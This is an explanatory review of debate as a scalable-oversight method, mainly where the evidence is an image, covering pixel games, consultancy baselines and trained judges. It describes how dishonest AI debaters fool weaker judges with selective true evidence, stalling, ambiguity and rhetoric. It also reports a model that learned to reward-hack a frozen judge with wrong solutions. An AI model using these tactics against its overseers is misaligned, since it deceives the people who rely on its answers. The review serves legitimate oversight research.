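# Debate as a method of AI oversight when the evidence is an image

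## How debate works, and what changes when the evidence is an image

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems each argue to win the verdict of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Such methods are needed because developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, which works only as long as the raters can tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. The hope is that a second system with an incentive to find faults in the first one's answer could show the rater where to look.

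Most experiments on debate have used text. Two vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, can argue over an X-ray or a chart much as two language models argue over a short story. The judge still needs some access to the evidence, but it is less obvious what that access should be when the evidence is an image.

### The game and its central claim

The 2018 game has five steps:

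1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a zero-sum reward), so each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

The instruction to the judge can be loose. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". During training, the debater plays against a copy of itself many times and learns from the verdicts. Afterwards, it can answer questions without a debate. In this original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to see which side wins.

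Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since an opponent can easily win by refuting a false statement. Irving and colleagues said the claim has to be tested empirically in each setting, and they listed ways it could fail. For instance, a judge who already believes the lie may ignore every rebuttal, and some rebuttals may be too technical for the judge to follow.

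A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The complete justification is a tree containing every argument and all the replies that could follow, but the debate follows a single branch. That branch is informative because Alice chose her strongest argument and Bob attacked it at the weakest point he could find. If Alice loses with her best argument, her others would presumably have done no better. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is stronger without being able to evaluate the moves.

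Formally, let *H* be a judge that runs a fast (polynomial-time) check and returns yes or no. If only Alice may make a statement *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which means that some statement passes the check. If Bob may reply with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that Alice has a statement that passes the check whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe extends far beyond what *H* could decide alone.

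Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob names that half. She splits it again and Bob points again, until a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about *n* splits. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models would do. The judge must be able to check the last item even if they can't count the primes, and this requirement matters when the evidence is an image.

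### Consultancy and the two gaps

To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They had the consultant argue for the right answer only half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where nobody contradicts a persuasive system. The baseline is rather easy to beat because a real system may well be right more than half of the time, so some later studies added harder baselines or compared debate with the judge's unaided answer.

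The experimenters also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters. They can create an information gap, where the debaters see evidence that the judge does not, or a capability gap, where debaters and judge see the same evidence but the debaters perceive or reason better. Scalable oversight is mainly meant for capability gaps. These were hard to arrange in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues used an information gap instead, and much of the work on text did the same.

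### What text debates have shown

The first clearly positive result came from human debaters. Michael and colleagues used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, recruited debaters mostly from the New York University debate team, and hid the stories from the judges. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference disappeared.

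In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges answered more accurately when models debated than when a single model acted as a consultant. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help, while human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60%. They also sampled several arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model, standing in for the judge, found most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, selecting for persuasiveness therefore helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, as the central claim of debate predicts.

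Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, moved from selection to training. Their debater, a small open model, played against itself and learned from the judge's confidence. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and training a consultant brought no comparable gain. Across all stages of training, judge accuracy was 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. It was 75% when the judge saw speeches from two consultants side by side, neither of which had seen the other's. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, and very little came from rebuttal, which is the part that the central claim is about.

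In all of this work, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found mixed results without that gap, on tasks that included questions about images the judge could see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have since proposed two conditions that may explain some of the variation. In their experiments, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem ruled on the solution. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, neither condition held and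 debate added nothing. Five pairings is a small sample, as they acknowledge, but anyone can measure both conditions before running a debate. They too found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that nearly all of the benefit came from one independent critique.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics using a weaker, frozen judge, meaning one that did not learn from the debates. With no opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding a critic that received whatever share of the reward the solver lost reduced this problem. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. The gain depended on a word limit for the critic, and limits of up to 150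 words worked. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

In newer studies, debate has mostly made human judges more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar science topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and did not improve after consultancy. Debate did correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and the debate group started about ten points lower than the consultancy group. Results for model judges were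 mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Some weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a common answer. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, and stronger judges did slightly worse. These results come from a single pair of models.

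Rhetoric is a more direct problem for the central claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They kept the facts of each story fixed and changed how one side argued, by adding jargon, length or fallacies, or by anchoring the judge on an early point. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which was wrong as often as it was right. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure does not estimate the effect in an average debate. However, a debater trained to win would select manipulations in much the same way.

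### Checked quotations and unchecked descriptions

The studies with hidden stories all relied on software to check the debaters' quotations against the text. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the judge saw exact matches tagged as verified and everything else tagged as unverified, and was told to trust only the verified quotations. Model judges sometimes believed the others anyway. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters could show up to about 1.8% of an average story per round, in highlighted excerpts that the judge knew to be verbatim.

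Khan and colleagues also measured what the verified quotations contributed. When debaters gave arguments without quotations, judges were less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments, on balance, helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers warned that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has not read the original could not tell.

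Irving and colleagues had already stated the condition in general form. When a question comes with more material than a judge can take in, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, but debate works only if what they reveal cannot be a lie. One of their examples of such a question is whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory of the early universe. If two debaters argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails and nobody shows the coin, the judge learns nothing, however long they argue.

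A debater's claims about the evidence are harder to check when the evidence is an image. In a debate about a story, a debater can quote a line word for word, and a string comparison can confirm whether it appears in the story. But a debater who writes that a lesion on a scan has a smooth edge is interpreting the image, and there is no passage to match that description against. A program that could check the claim would itself have to be a vision system, which would make its own errors.

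A debater can show the judge part of the image. Software can confirm that a crop comes from the original about as easily as it can confirm a quotation, so an unaltered crop meets the 2018 condition. But this check cannot establish that the crop represents the whole image. A crop showing six people standing shoulder to shoulder in a nearly empty square looks like part of a crowd, even though every pixel is genuine. Irving and colleagues noted the same danger in their pixel game, where a dishonest player cannot lie about a pixel but can choose pixels that fool the judge.

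Quotations are open to this as well. In a debate about why a family is travelling, from the study by Arnesen and colleagues, one side quotes a relative's plan to build up a community and the other quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made. Images are probably more open to it, because a sentence usually conveys some of its context, whereas a small patch of an image can look like several different things until the judge sees what surrounds it.

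There are three ways to give the judge the evidence in an image. The debaters can reveal pieces of it, as in the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, where the judge saw only four or six pixels. They can describe it in words to a blind judge, which reads the arguments but cannot see the image. Or the judge can look at the whole image. Revealed pieces and descriptions both create an information gap, but only revealed pieces guarantee that the evidence the judge receives is really in the image. A judge who has only descriptions must rely on the opposing debater to contradict a false one. When the judge has the whole image, any remaining gap is in capability, because the judge may still fail to make out what the debaters are arguing about.

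## Debates in which the judge sees only a few pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images instead. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit that the judge cannot see. They take turns revealing single pixels, which they cannot alter, and after four or six pixels the judge decides which player named the right digit. The full image represents what a strong AI system understands but its judge does not, and each pixel represents one point in an argument.

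### The digit game

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with light strokes on a black background. The judge was a small neural network whose input had two layers, one marking which pixels the players had uncovered and the other giving the brightness of those pixels, with zeros everywhere else. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on labelled digits, uncovering nonzero (non-black) pixels from the stroke at random. A judge trained on six pixels per image identified the right digit 59.4% of the time, and one trained on four pixels did so 48.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

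Both judges were then frozen for the debates. To keep learning, they would have needed the true labels, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The experimenters made one player honest and the other a liar. The game goes as follows:

1. Both players name a digit. The honest player names the true one and the liar names any other.
2. They take turns uncovering one nonzero pixel at a time, until each has uncovered two or three.
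3. The judge computes a score for each of the ten digits from the uncovered pixels. The player whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores do not count.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She uncovers pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. Bob, who is honest, uncovers pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have nothing. After seeing six pixels, the judge correctly picks 5.

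Both players choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. The search tries out many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, it runs 10,000 trials, called rollouts, each of which follows a sequence of pixels to the end of the game and gets the judge's verdict. To avoid settling on one pixel too early, the search gives weight to each pixel *a* in proportion to √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)), where *N*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried that pixel and Σ*N* is the total over all pixels. The player then makes the move that the search tried most often.

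The players are about as strong as the game allows, because they can query the judge on the actual image before they move. A trained debater would have to predict the judge's verdict.

### What precommitment changes

Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without precommitment, the rule that a debater must name its answer before any evidence is shown. The table gives the percentage of test images on which the honest player won.

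| Pixels | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

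With precommitment, debate therefore raised judge accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The researchers played nine games on every image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. If the games were independent coin tosses, the honest player would win all nine on only one image in 512. It is therefore fairer to compare the 88.9% with the accuracy on random pixels than with 50%, because there too the true digit has to outscore all nine others. Noise in the results also favours the liar, who needs to win only one of the nine games, so the researchers averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest player won on 87.7% of images with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

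Without precommitment, the judge names whichever of the ten digits scores highest, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The liar can therefore start by making the image look like a 6 and switch to a 3 once the honest player's pixels have ruled out the 6. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, this flexibility removes almost all of the benefit of debate. The judge is right 51.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% on random pixels. With precommitment, the liar can still pick the most promising lie for each image but then has to defend it to the end. Similarly, in the holiday debate, Alice should lose if she answers the case for Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

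Moving second is an advantage in both versions. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, so the order matters only for what the players know when they choose. If the player who moves first had a winning strategy, the other could copy it and ignore the opponent's moves. Kovařík and Carey (2019) gave the general form of this advantage in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be the judge's confidence in the true answer after the honest player reveals *x* and the liar reveals *y*. Then

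max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *v*(*x*, *y*) ≤ min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *v*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is what the honest player can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is what they can guarantee by moving second, knowing the liar's move.

They also drew a practical test from this. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In the digit game without precommitment, swapping the order changes the honest player's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, it changes by about 3 points in both cases. Some of the larger gap may come from the search method, though. When Kovařík and four collaborators repeated the experiment in 2019, moving second was a huge advantage for players who searched little, but mostly stopped mattering for players who searched a lot. They suspected that the search is easier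 when there are fewer moves to look ahead.

Random pixels are a weak baseline. Irving and colleagues did not test consultancy, in which a single player would choose all the pixels in support of one digit. Their result therefore does not show how much of the benefit comes from having two opposed players and how much comes from having half of the pixels chosen by someone who knows the answer and wants the judge to find it. A 2026 version of the experiment did test consultancy.

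### How true pixels mislead

Irving and colleagues attributed the honest player's success to images being more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than pixels that make one for a lie. With six pixels, some lie still won on 11.1% of images. The judge's errors on random pixels have no obvious pattern, but the successful lies are mostly claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

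The likely cause is the rule that players may uncover only nonzero pixels. Most of the stroke of a 5 lies where an 8 would also have a stroke. The two digits differ in the gaps, where an 8 would close its loops and a 5 has only black background. To refute the lie, the honest player would have to show that a gap is black, which the rule forbids. Allowing players to uncover black pixels would probably fix this problem.

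Kovařík and Carey described other problems that would be harder to fix by changing the rules. They studied a simplified debate, called feature debate, in which the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the debate is about some quantity that depends on them. Each debater truthfully reveals *N* features. The judge then makes the estimate that would be correct if those features had been picked at random. The frozen judge in the digit game is in much the same position, because it was trained on random pixels and has no way to account for the debaters' motives in choosing which pixels to reveal.

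If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater can reveal all of them and win. If it depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the judge must decide whether ten features are all on, where each is equally likely to be on or off, and all ten are in fact on. An honest debater with three turns can reveal only three of them, and the dishonest debater spends its turns on irrelevant features. Seven relevant features are still unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 128, even though neither debater has made a false statement.

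A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that seems to rule out the true answer unless a second, equally unlikely fact cancels it. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the second fact, or several turns if the explanation has many parts, and the judge may lose patience before hearing the rest of the case. Some questions are unstable whatever the debaters do. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of features are on, a single unseen feature can leave the judge 50% confident in each answer.

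Debate does better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The judge can then add the pieces up, using the logarithm of the odds:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence shown for − evidence shown against.

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same stroke, so pixels are not independent pieces of evidence. If they were, each debater would reveal its strongest pixels, and the order of turns would not matter. The judge's remaining error, measured in log-odds, would be the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to show.

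Testing helpful and hostile selection separately can show how far selected evidence can be trusted. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a classifier called Arthur receives features of an input from two selectors. Merlin chooses features meant to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana chooses features meant to lead it to a wrong one. The researchers use Arthur's performance with each selector on test data to derive a minimum for how much Merlin's features reveal about the class. The digit experiment includes only the mixed case, in which each side selects half of the pixels.

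### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also designed a three-person game that uses language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The debaters can tell the judge anything, true or false. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, and that pixel is guaranteed to be genuine. Because people might be honest out of habit, the researchers suggested assigning sides at random, so that one debater has to lie.

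"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a photograph of a cat. Alice says that it shows a cat, and Bob claims that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob needs another explanation for something green in that spot, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and that this is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that a blade of grass would continue, so there would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob says that the pixel at the top is green, Alice can uncover it, and the judge will see that it isn't. If he agrees that it isn't green, he has to explain why the grass stops there. Eventually he runs out of plausible explanations, and Alice uncovers the pixel they disagree about.

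Each debater can reveal only one pixel but can describe as many as they like in words. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is brown. If that is false, Bob can win the game by revealing the pixel. If he reveals no pixel, the judge can treat this as an admission that Alice was right. Bob or Alice can challenge any colour the other mentions in the same way, so the evidence is limited by the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it rather than by the number of pixels revealed.

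A debate can even end before either pixel is revealed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on how well people judge debates, includes a game about a photograph of a puppy in front of a brick wall. The honest player marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player answers that the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick, and the liar replies that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player says that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but that the area is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

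Kovařík and Carey described three ways a debater can get caught in such a game. A claim may contradict the debater's answer, contradict something the debater said earlier, or be specific enough for the judge to check. A player in the digit game commits only to a digit, while every statement in the photograph game is a further commitment. Kovařík and Carey considered such commitments critical to whether debate works, but their feature debate leaves them out, so its failures may overstate the problem for debates in natural language.

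The method works best when a disagreement comes down to the colour of one pixel, but many disagreements about photographs don't. A single light pixel could be a whisker, which is good evidence for a cat, or a reflection on dark fur. A liar who calls light grey "medium grey" risks little, because a judge who sees one grey pixel on its own can't tell which description is better. Two debaters might also agree on every pixel's colour and still disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or a shadow. The judge then has to decide which interpretation is more plausible, and uncovering a pixel won't help much.

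### Only informal games

Irving and colleagues played the photograph game only informally. They found lying extremely difficult, as long as the players knew what they were doing, and the honest player usually won. To make the game fairer to the liar, they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information.

According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a judge could ruin the debate game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest player can read them off the image, while the liar has to invent an animal and keep the details consistent. The judge would then be detecting how hard it is for a person to lie quickly, which may not be hard for an AI system. Honesty may also win simply because the liars haven't practised and are bad at lying. For these reasons, the 2019 paper advised caution about running a full experiment without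 more careful design, although the game met most of its criteria for a good test: the debaters know the true answer, the judge doesn't, and there is an endless supply of photographs.

No formal study of the single-pixel game with human judges appears to have followed. OpenAI's next experiments with people used physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe them in *Writeup*, a summary of the team's work in late 2019. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, even intelligent and motivated judges did not reliably find it in about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of their case.

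When the researchers introduced stricter formats, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity instead, claiming to have meant whatever suited them. This is harder to do with a photograph, because a rectangle marks an exact place, whereas an unfamiliar physics concept is hard to define precisely in 250 characters. So even if honesty wins the photograph game, narrowing the disagreement in the same way may fail on questions where nobody can point at the thing in dispute. To counter the ambiguity, the researchers let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with one another, and then show the judge any inconsistent answers.

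Later studies with human judges have mostly used text as well. Carro et al. and Liu et al. both gave participants finished transcripts, which at least prevent a judge from catching a liar by demanding quick answers. A formal version of the photograph game could also use transcripts.

### Training a classifier with the game

In both of their games, Irving and colleagues decided in advance who would be honest. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to win would learn it. The digit game does not quite meet that condition, because on about one image in nine, some lie beats the truth. A debater trained only to win would have a reason to tell that lie. But the win rate is only a rough guide to what such a debater would choose, since a lie that beats the true digit might lose to a different lie, in which case every answer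 can be beaten.

In their 2019 project, Kovařík and his collaborators then used debate to train a classifier. The classifier saw the whole image and proposed a digit. Two players held a six-pixel debate about that digit before a frozen judge, and the player opposing it did not have to precommit. The researchers adjusted the classifier towards the proposed digit if it won and left the classifier unchanged if it lost. The classifier never received the true labels.

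Training was stable, and the classifier's accuracy was considerably higher than the honest player's win rate in the debates it learned from. The researchers thought that some of the judge's errors had probably cancelled out over many images. This is encouraging for debate as a training method because it suggests that a model can learn to be more accurate than the individual verdicts it is trained on.

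However, the true labels entered the process indirectly, because the judge had learned from them. The debaters were also weak, because the researchers gave them only 100 rollouts per move to save computing time. The researchers expected training on these debates to work about as well as training on debates with random moves. The classifier's accuracy therefore probably comes more from the judge and the averaging of its errors than from skilled debating.

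## What happens when the pixel judge is trained on the debates

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the version of the pixel experiment that tests consultancy. It also covers judges trained on the debates, which can learn to allow for the players' motives. The post has not been peer reviewed, but the researchers published their code, trained judges and a script that recomputes the tables.

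### Four cells out of 36

The researchers used three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values scores 10% on the whitened images, no better than guessing, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

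The judge is a small neural network that sees four of the 36 cells in a 6-by-6 grid laid over each image. The post calls each of the 58,905 possible choices of four cells a mask. A similar network that sees the full image serves as a ceiling, with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 70.9% on CIFAR-10.

For each image, the researchers found the four-cell mask that made the judge most confident in the full-image network's answer. Given these masks, the judge came within 2.3 percentage points of the full-image network on every dataset. The experiments test whether agents that optimize only for a high score will choose such masks.

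No agent in these experiments has to be honest. In the 2018 experiment, one player always defended the true digit, but here the consultant or first debater names whichever class will earn the highest score from the judge. The agents are search procedures and need no training. A consultant compares classes and masks and picks the pair that the judge scores highest. In a debate, the first debater names a class, and the two sides then take turns choosing cells, either two cells each in a single exchange (two turns) or one cell at a time (four turns). Both sides use minimax, which means each makes the move that is best for it if the other replies as well as possible.

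This makes it possible to measure selection accuracy, which is how often the first debater or the consultant commits to the correct answer, separately from judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's final answer is correct. The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main measure, for a reason given in another LessWrong post, *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*. If developers use debate only to train a model, the opponent and the judge are gone once the model is in use, so what matters is whether the model learned to give correct answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) also argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment and proposes one based on the agents' scores.

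The distinction matters less if a debate takes place every time someone needs an answer. A doctor who reads a debate about a scan before choosing a treatment acts on the judge's answer, so the judge's accuracy is what matters for the patient.

### Three rules for the opponent

The researchers tried three scoring rules, which differ in what the opponent must commit to. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability the judge assigns to class *c* after seeing the four cells, and let *a* be the first debater's class.

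- Under the critic-only rule, the opponent names no class. The first debater tries to make *p*(*a*) as high as possible and the opponent tries to make it as low as possible.
- Under the early-naming rule, the opponent names a class *b* as soon as it has heard *a*, before any cells are visible. The first debater's payoff is *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*).
- Under the late-naming rule, the opponent names *b* once all four cells are visible. It will pick whichever class the judge then scores highest, so the first debater's payoff is *p*(*a*) − max*_b* *p*(*b*).

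Under the critic-only rule, the opponent never has to defend an alternative. This makes criticism easy and can leave the judge with too little confidence in a correct answer.

Early naming gives the opponent something to defend, but it can also remove the reason to show useful evidence. Suppose the image is a 7 and the first debater says so. If 7 will outscore every other digit whatever the opponent reveals, the opponent does better by also saying 7 than by naming another digit and losing. The payoff is then *p*(7) − *p*(7) = 0 whichever cells are revealed, so neither debater has a reason to prefer one cell to another.

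This happened when the researchers trained judges on early-naming debates without telling them which classes the debaters had named. On MNIST, judge accuracy was about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% that a judge gets from random masks. The first debater still named the right digit 93.8% of the time in two-turn debates, but an experimenter who looked only at judge accuracy would conclude that the debates were useless.

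Late naming avoids the problem. The first debater's payoff can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if its class ranks highest given the cells shown. The first debater therefore has to show good evidence, while the opponent looks for cells that would make another class rank higher. Judge accuracy in the same setting was 87.8%.

Another way to avoid the problem is to forbid the two sides from naming the same answer, as the 2018 digit game did. The researchers advise against this because a rule like that can't be enforced reliably when answers are free-form. Two radiology reports, for example, might describe the same finding in different words.

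### Debate against a frozen judge

The researchers first trained the judge on random masks and then froze it, as in 2018. These experiments all use the critic-only rule and exhaustive search. The table gives selection accuracy as a percentage for agents at full strength. For the averaged judge, the researchers run the judge on all 58,905 masks of an image, average its probabilities and take the top class, so this method involves no selection of evidence.

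| Images | Judge on one random mask | Averaged judge | Consultancy | Four-turn debate | Full-image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

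Debate beats consultancy on all six datasets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points if two-turn debates are included. Consultancy does worst on whitened CIFAR-10. On about two-thirds of those images, the judge's highest confidence under any mask is in a wrong class, so a consultant that can search every mask will find that mask and name the wrong class.

However, debate has almost no advantage over the averaged judge. At full strength, debate scores between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than the averaged judge. Averaging works well here because a random set of cells usually points weakly towards the true class, and the judge's mistakes on different masks mostly cancel out. Kovařík and his collaborators gave the same explanation for their classifier's accuracy.

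The MNIST results also help explain the 2018 experiment. Judge accuracy on the ordinary digits was 89.9% with four-turn debate and 90.4% with consultancy. The debate figure is close to what Irving and colleagues found with six pixels and precommitment. So on these digits, an agent that selects the evidence is enough to greatly improve the judge's accuracy over random evidence, even if the agent has no opponent and optimizes only its own score. The comparison with the 2018 experiment is not exact, because a cell contains many pixels and the 2018 players had fixed roles.

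### Quantilization as a dial on strength

Full-strength agents find the most effective move out of thousands, which no real system would do reliably. To see what weaker agents do, the researchers used quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options from best to worst and picks one at random from the top *k*. With *k* = 1 it always picks the best option, and with *k* equal to the number of options it chooses at random from all of them.

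Quantilization is meant to limit the damage from options that score well for bad reasons. If an agent picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted set of options, no option is more than 1/*q* times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the agent picked at random from the whole set. The expected harm is therefore also at most 1/*q* times as large. Suppose only one of the 58,905 masks would fool the judge completely. A maximiser shows that mask every time, while an agent that picks from the top tenth shows it at most once in about 5,900 games.

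The researchers quantilized the choice of cells but not the choice of class, since a random class would be wrong nine times out of ten. The consultant names the class with the highest average score over its top *k* masks and shows one of those masks at random. At zero strength, it averages over every mask, so it picks the same class as the averaged judge from the table.

The consultant's selection accuracy falls on all six datasets as the consultant gets stronger. From zero to full strength, it drops by 3.1 points on ordinary MNIST and 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. In debate between equally strong agents, accuracy stays roughly flat. At its best strength on each dataset, debate beats the averaged judge by 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 points on MNIST and less than one point on the other four.

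Judge accuracy, by contrast, rises at first as the consultant gets stronger and then falls on five of the six datasets. Some selection helps because most randomly chosen cells contain little information, but after a certain point the consultant starts to find masks that exploit the judge's errors. Accuracy peaks when the consultant is between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength, so a developer who kept making the consultant stronger would see accuracy improve for a long time before it fell.

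The best opponent strength also differs between the two measures. A stronger opponent makes the first debater name the true class slightly more often on nearly every dataset, but it lowers judge accuracy, because the opponent's cells are meant to confuse the case for that class. Tuning the debate for judge accuracy would therefore produce a strong first debater and a weak opponent, which is close to consultancy.

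These agents sometimes make poor moves, but each one still has the exact odds of every later move in the game. A weak human debater also misjudges what the other side will do, so the agents are not realistic models of limited debaters.

### Training the judge on the debates

In the other half of the study, the judge learns from the games it judges. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agents search for their best play against the current judge.
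2. The judge sees the resulting cells and gives a probability for each of the ten classes.
3. The researchers adjust the judge slightly towards the true label.
4. The agents search again, now against the adjusted judge.

A mask that fools the judge therefore stops working once the judge has trained on it enough times. Only the judge learns, so it doesn't have to adapt to debaters that are also changing, and the researchers had no trouble with unstable training. In a 2023 Anthropic progress update, Radhakrishnan had reported a similar experiment with text, where the judge learned from debates about long passages while the debaters were learning too.

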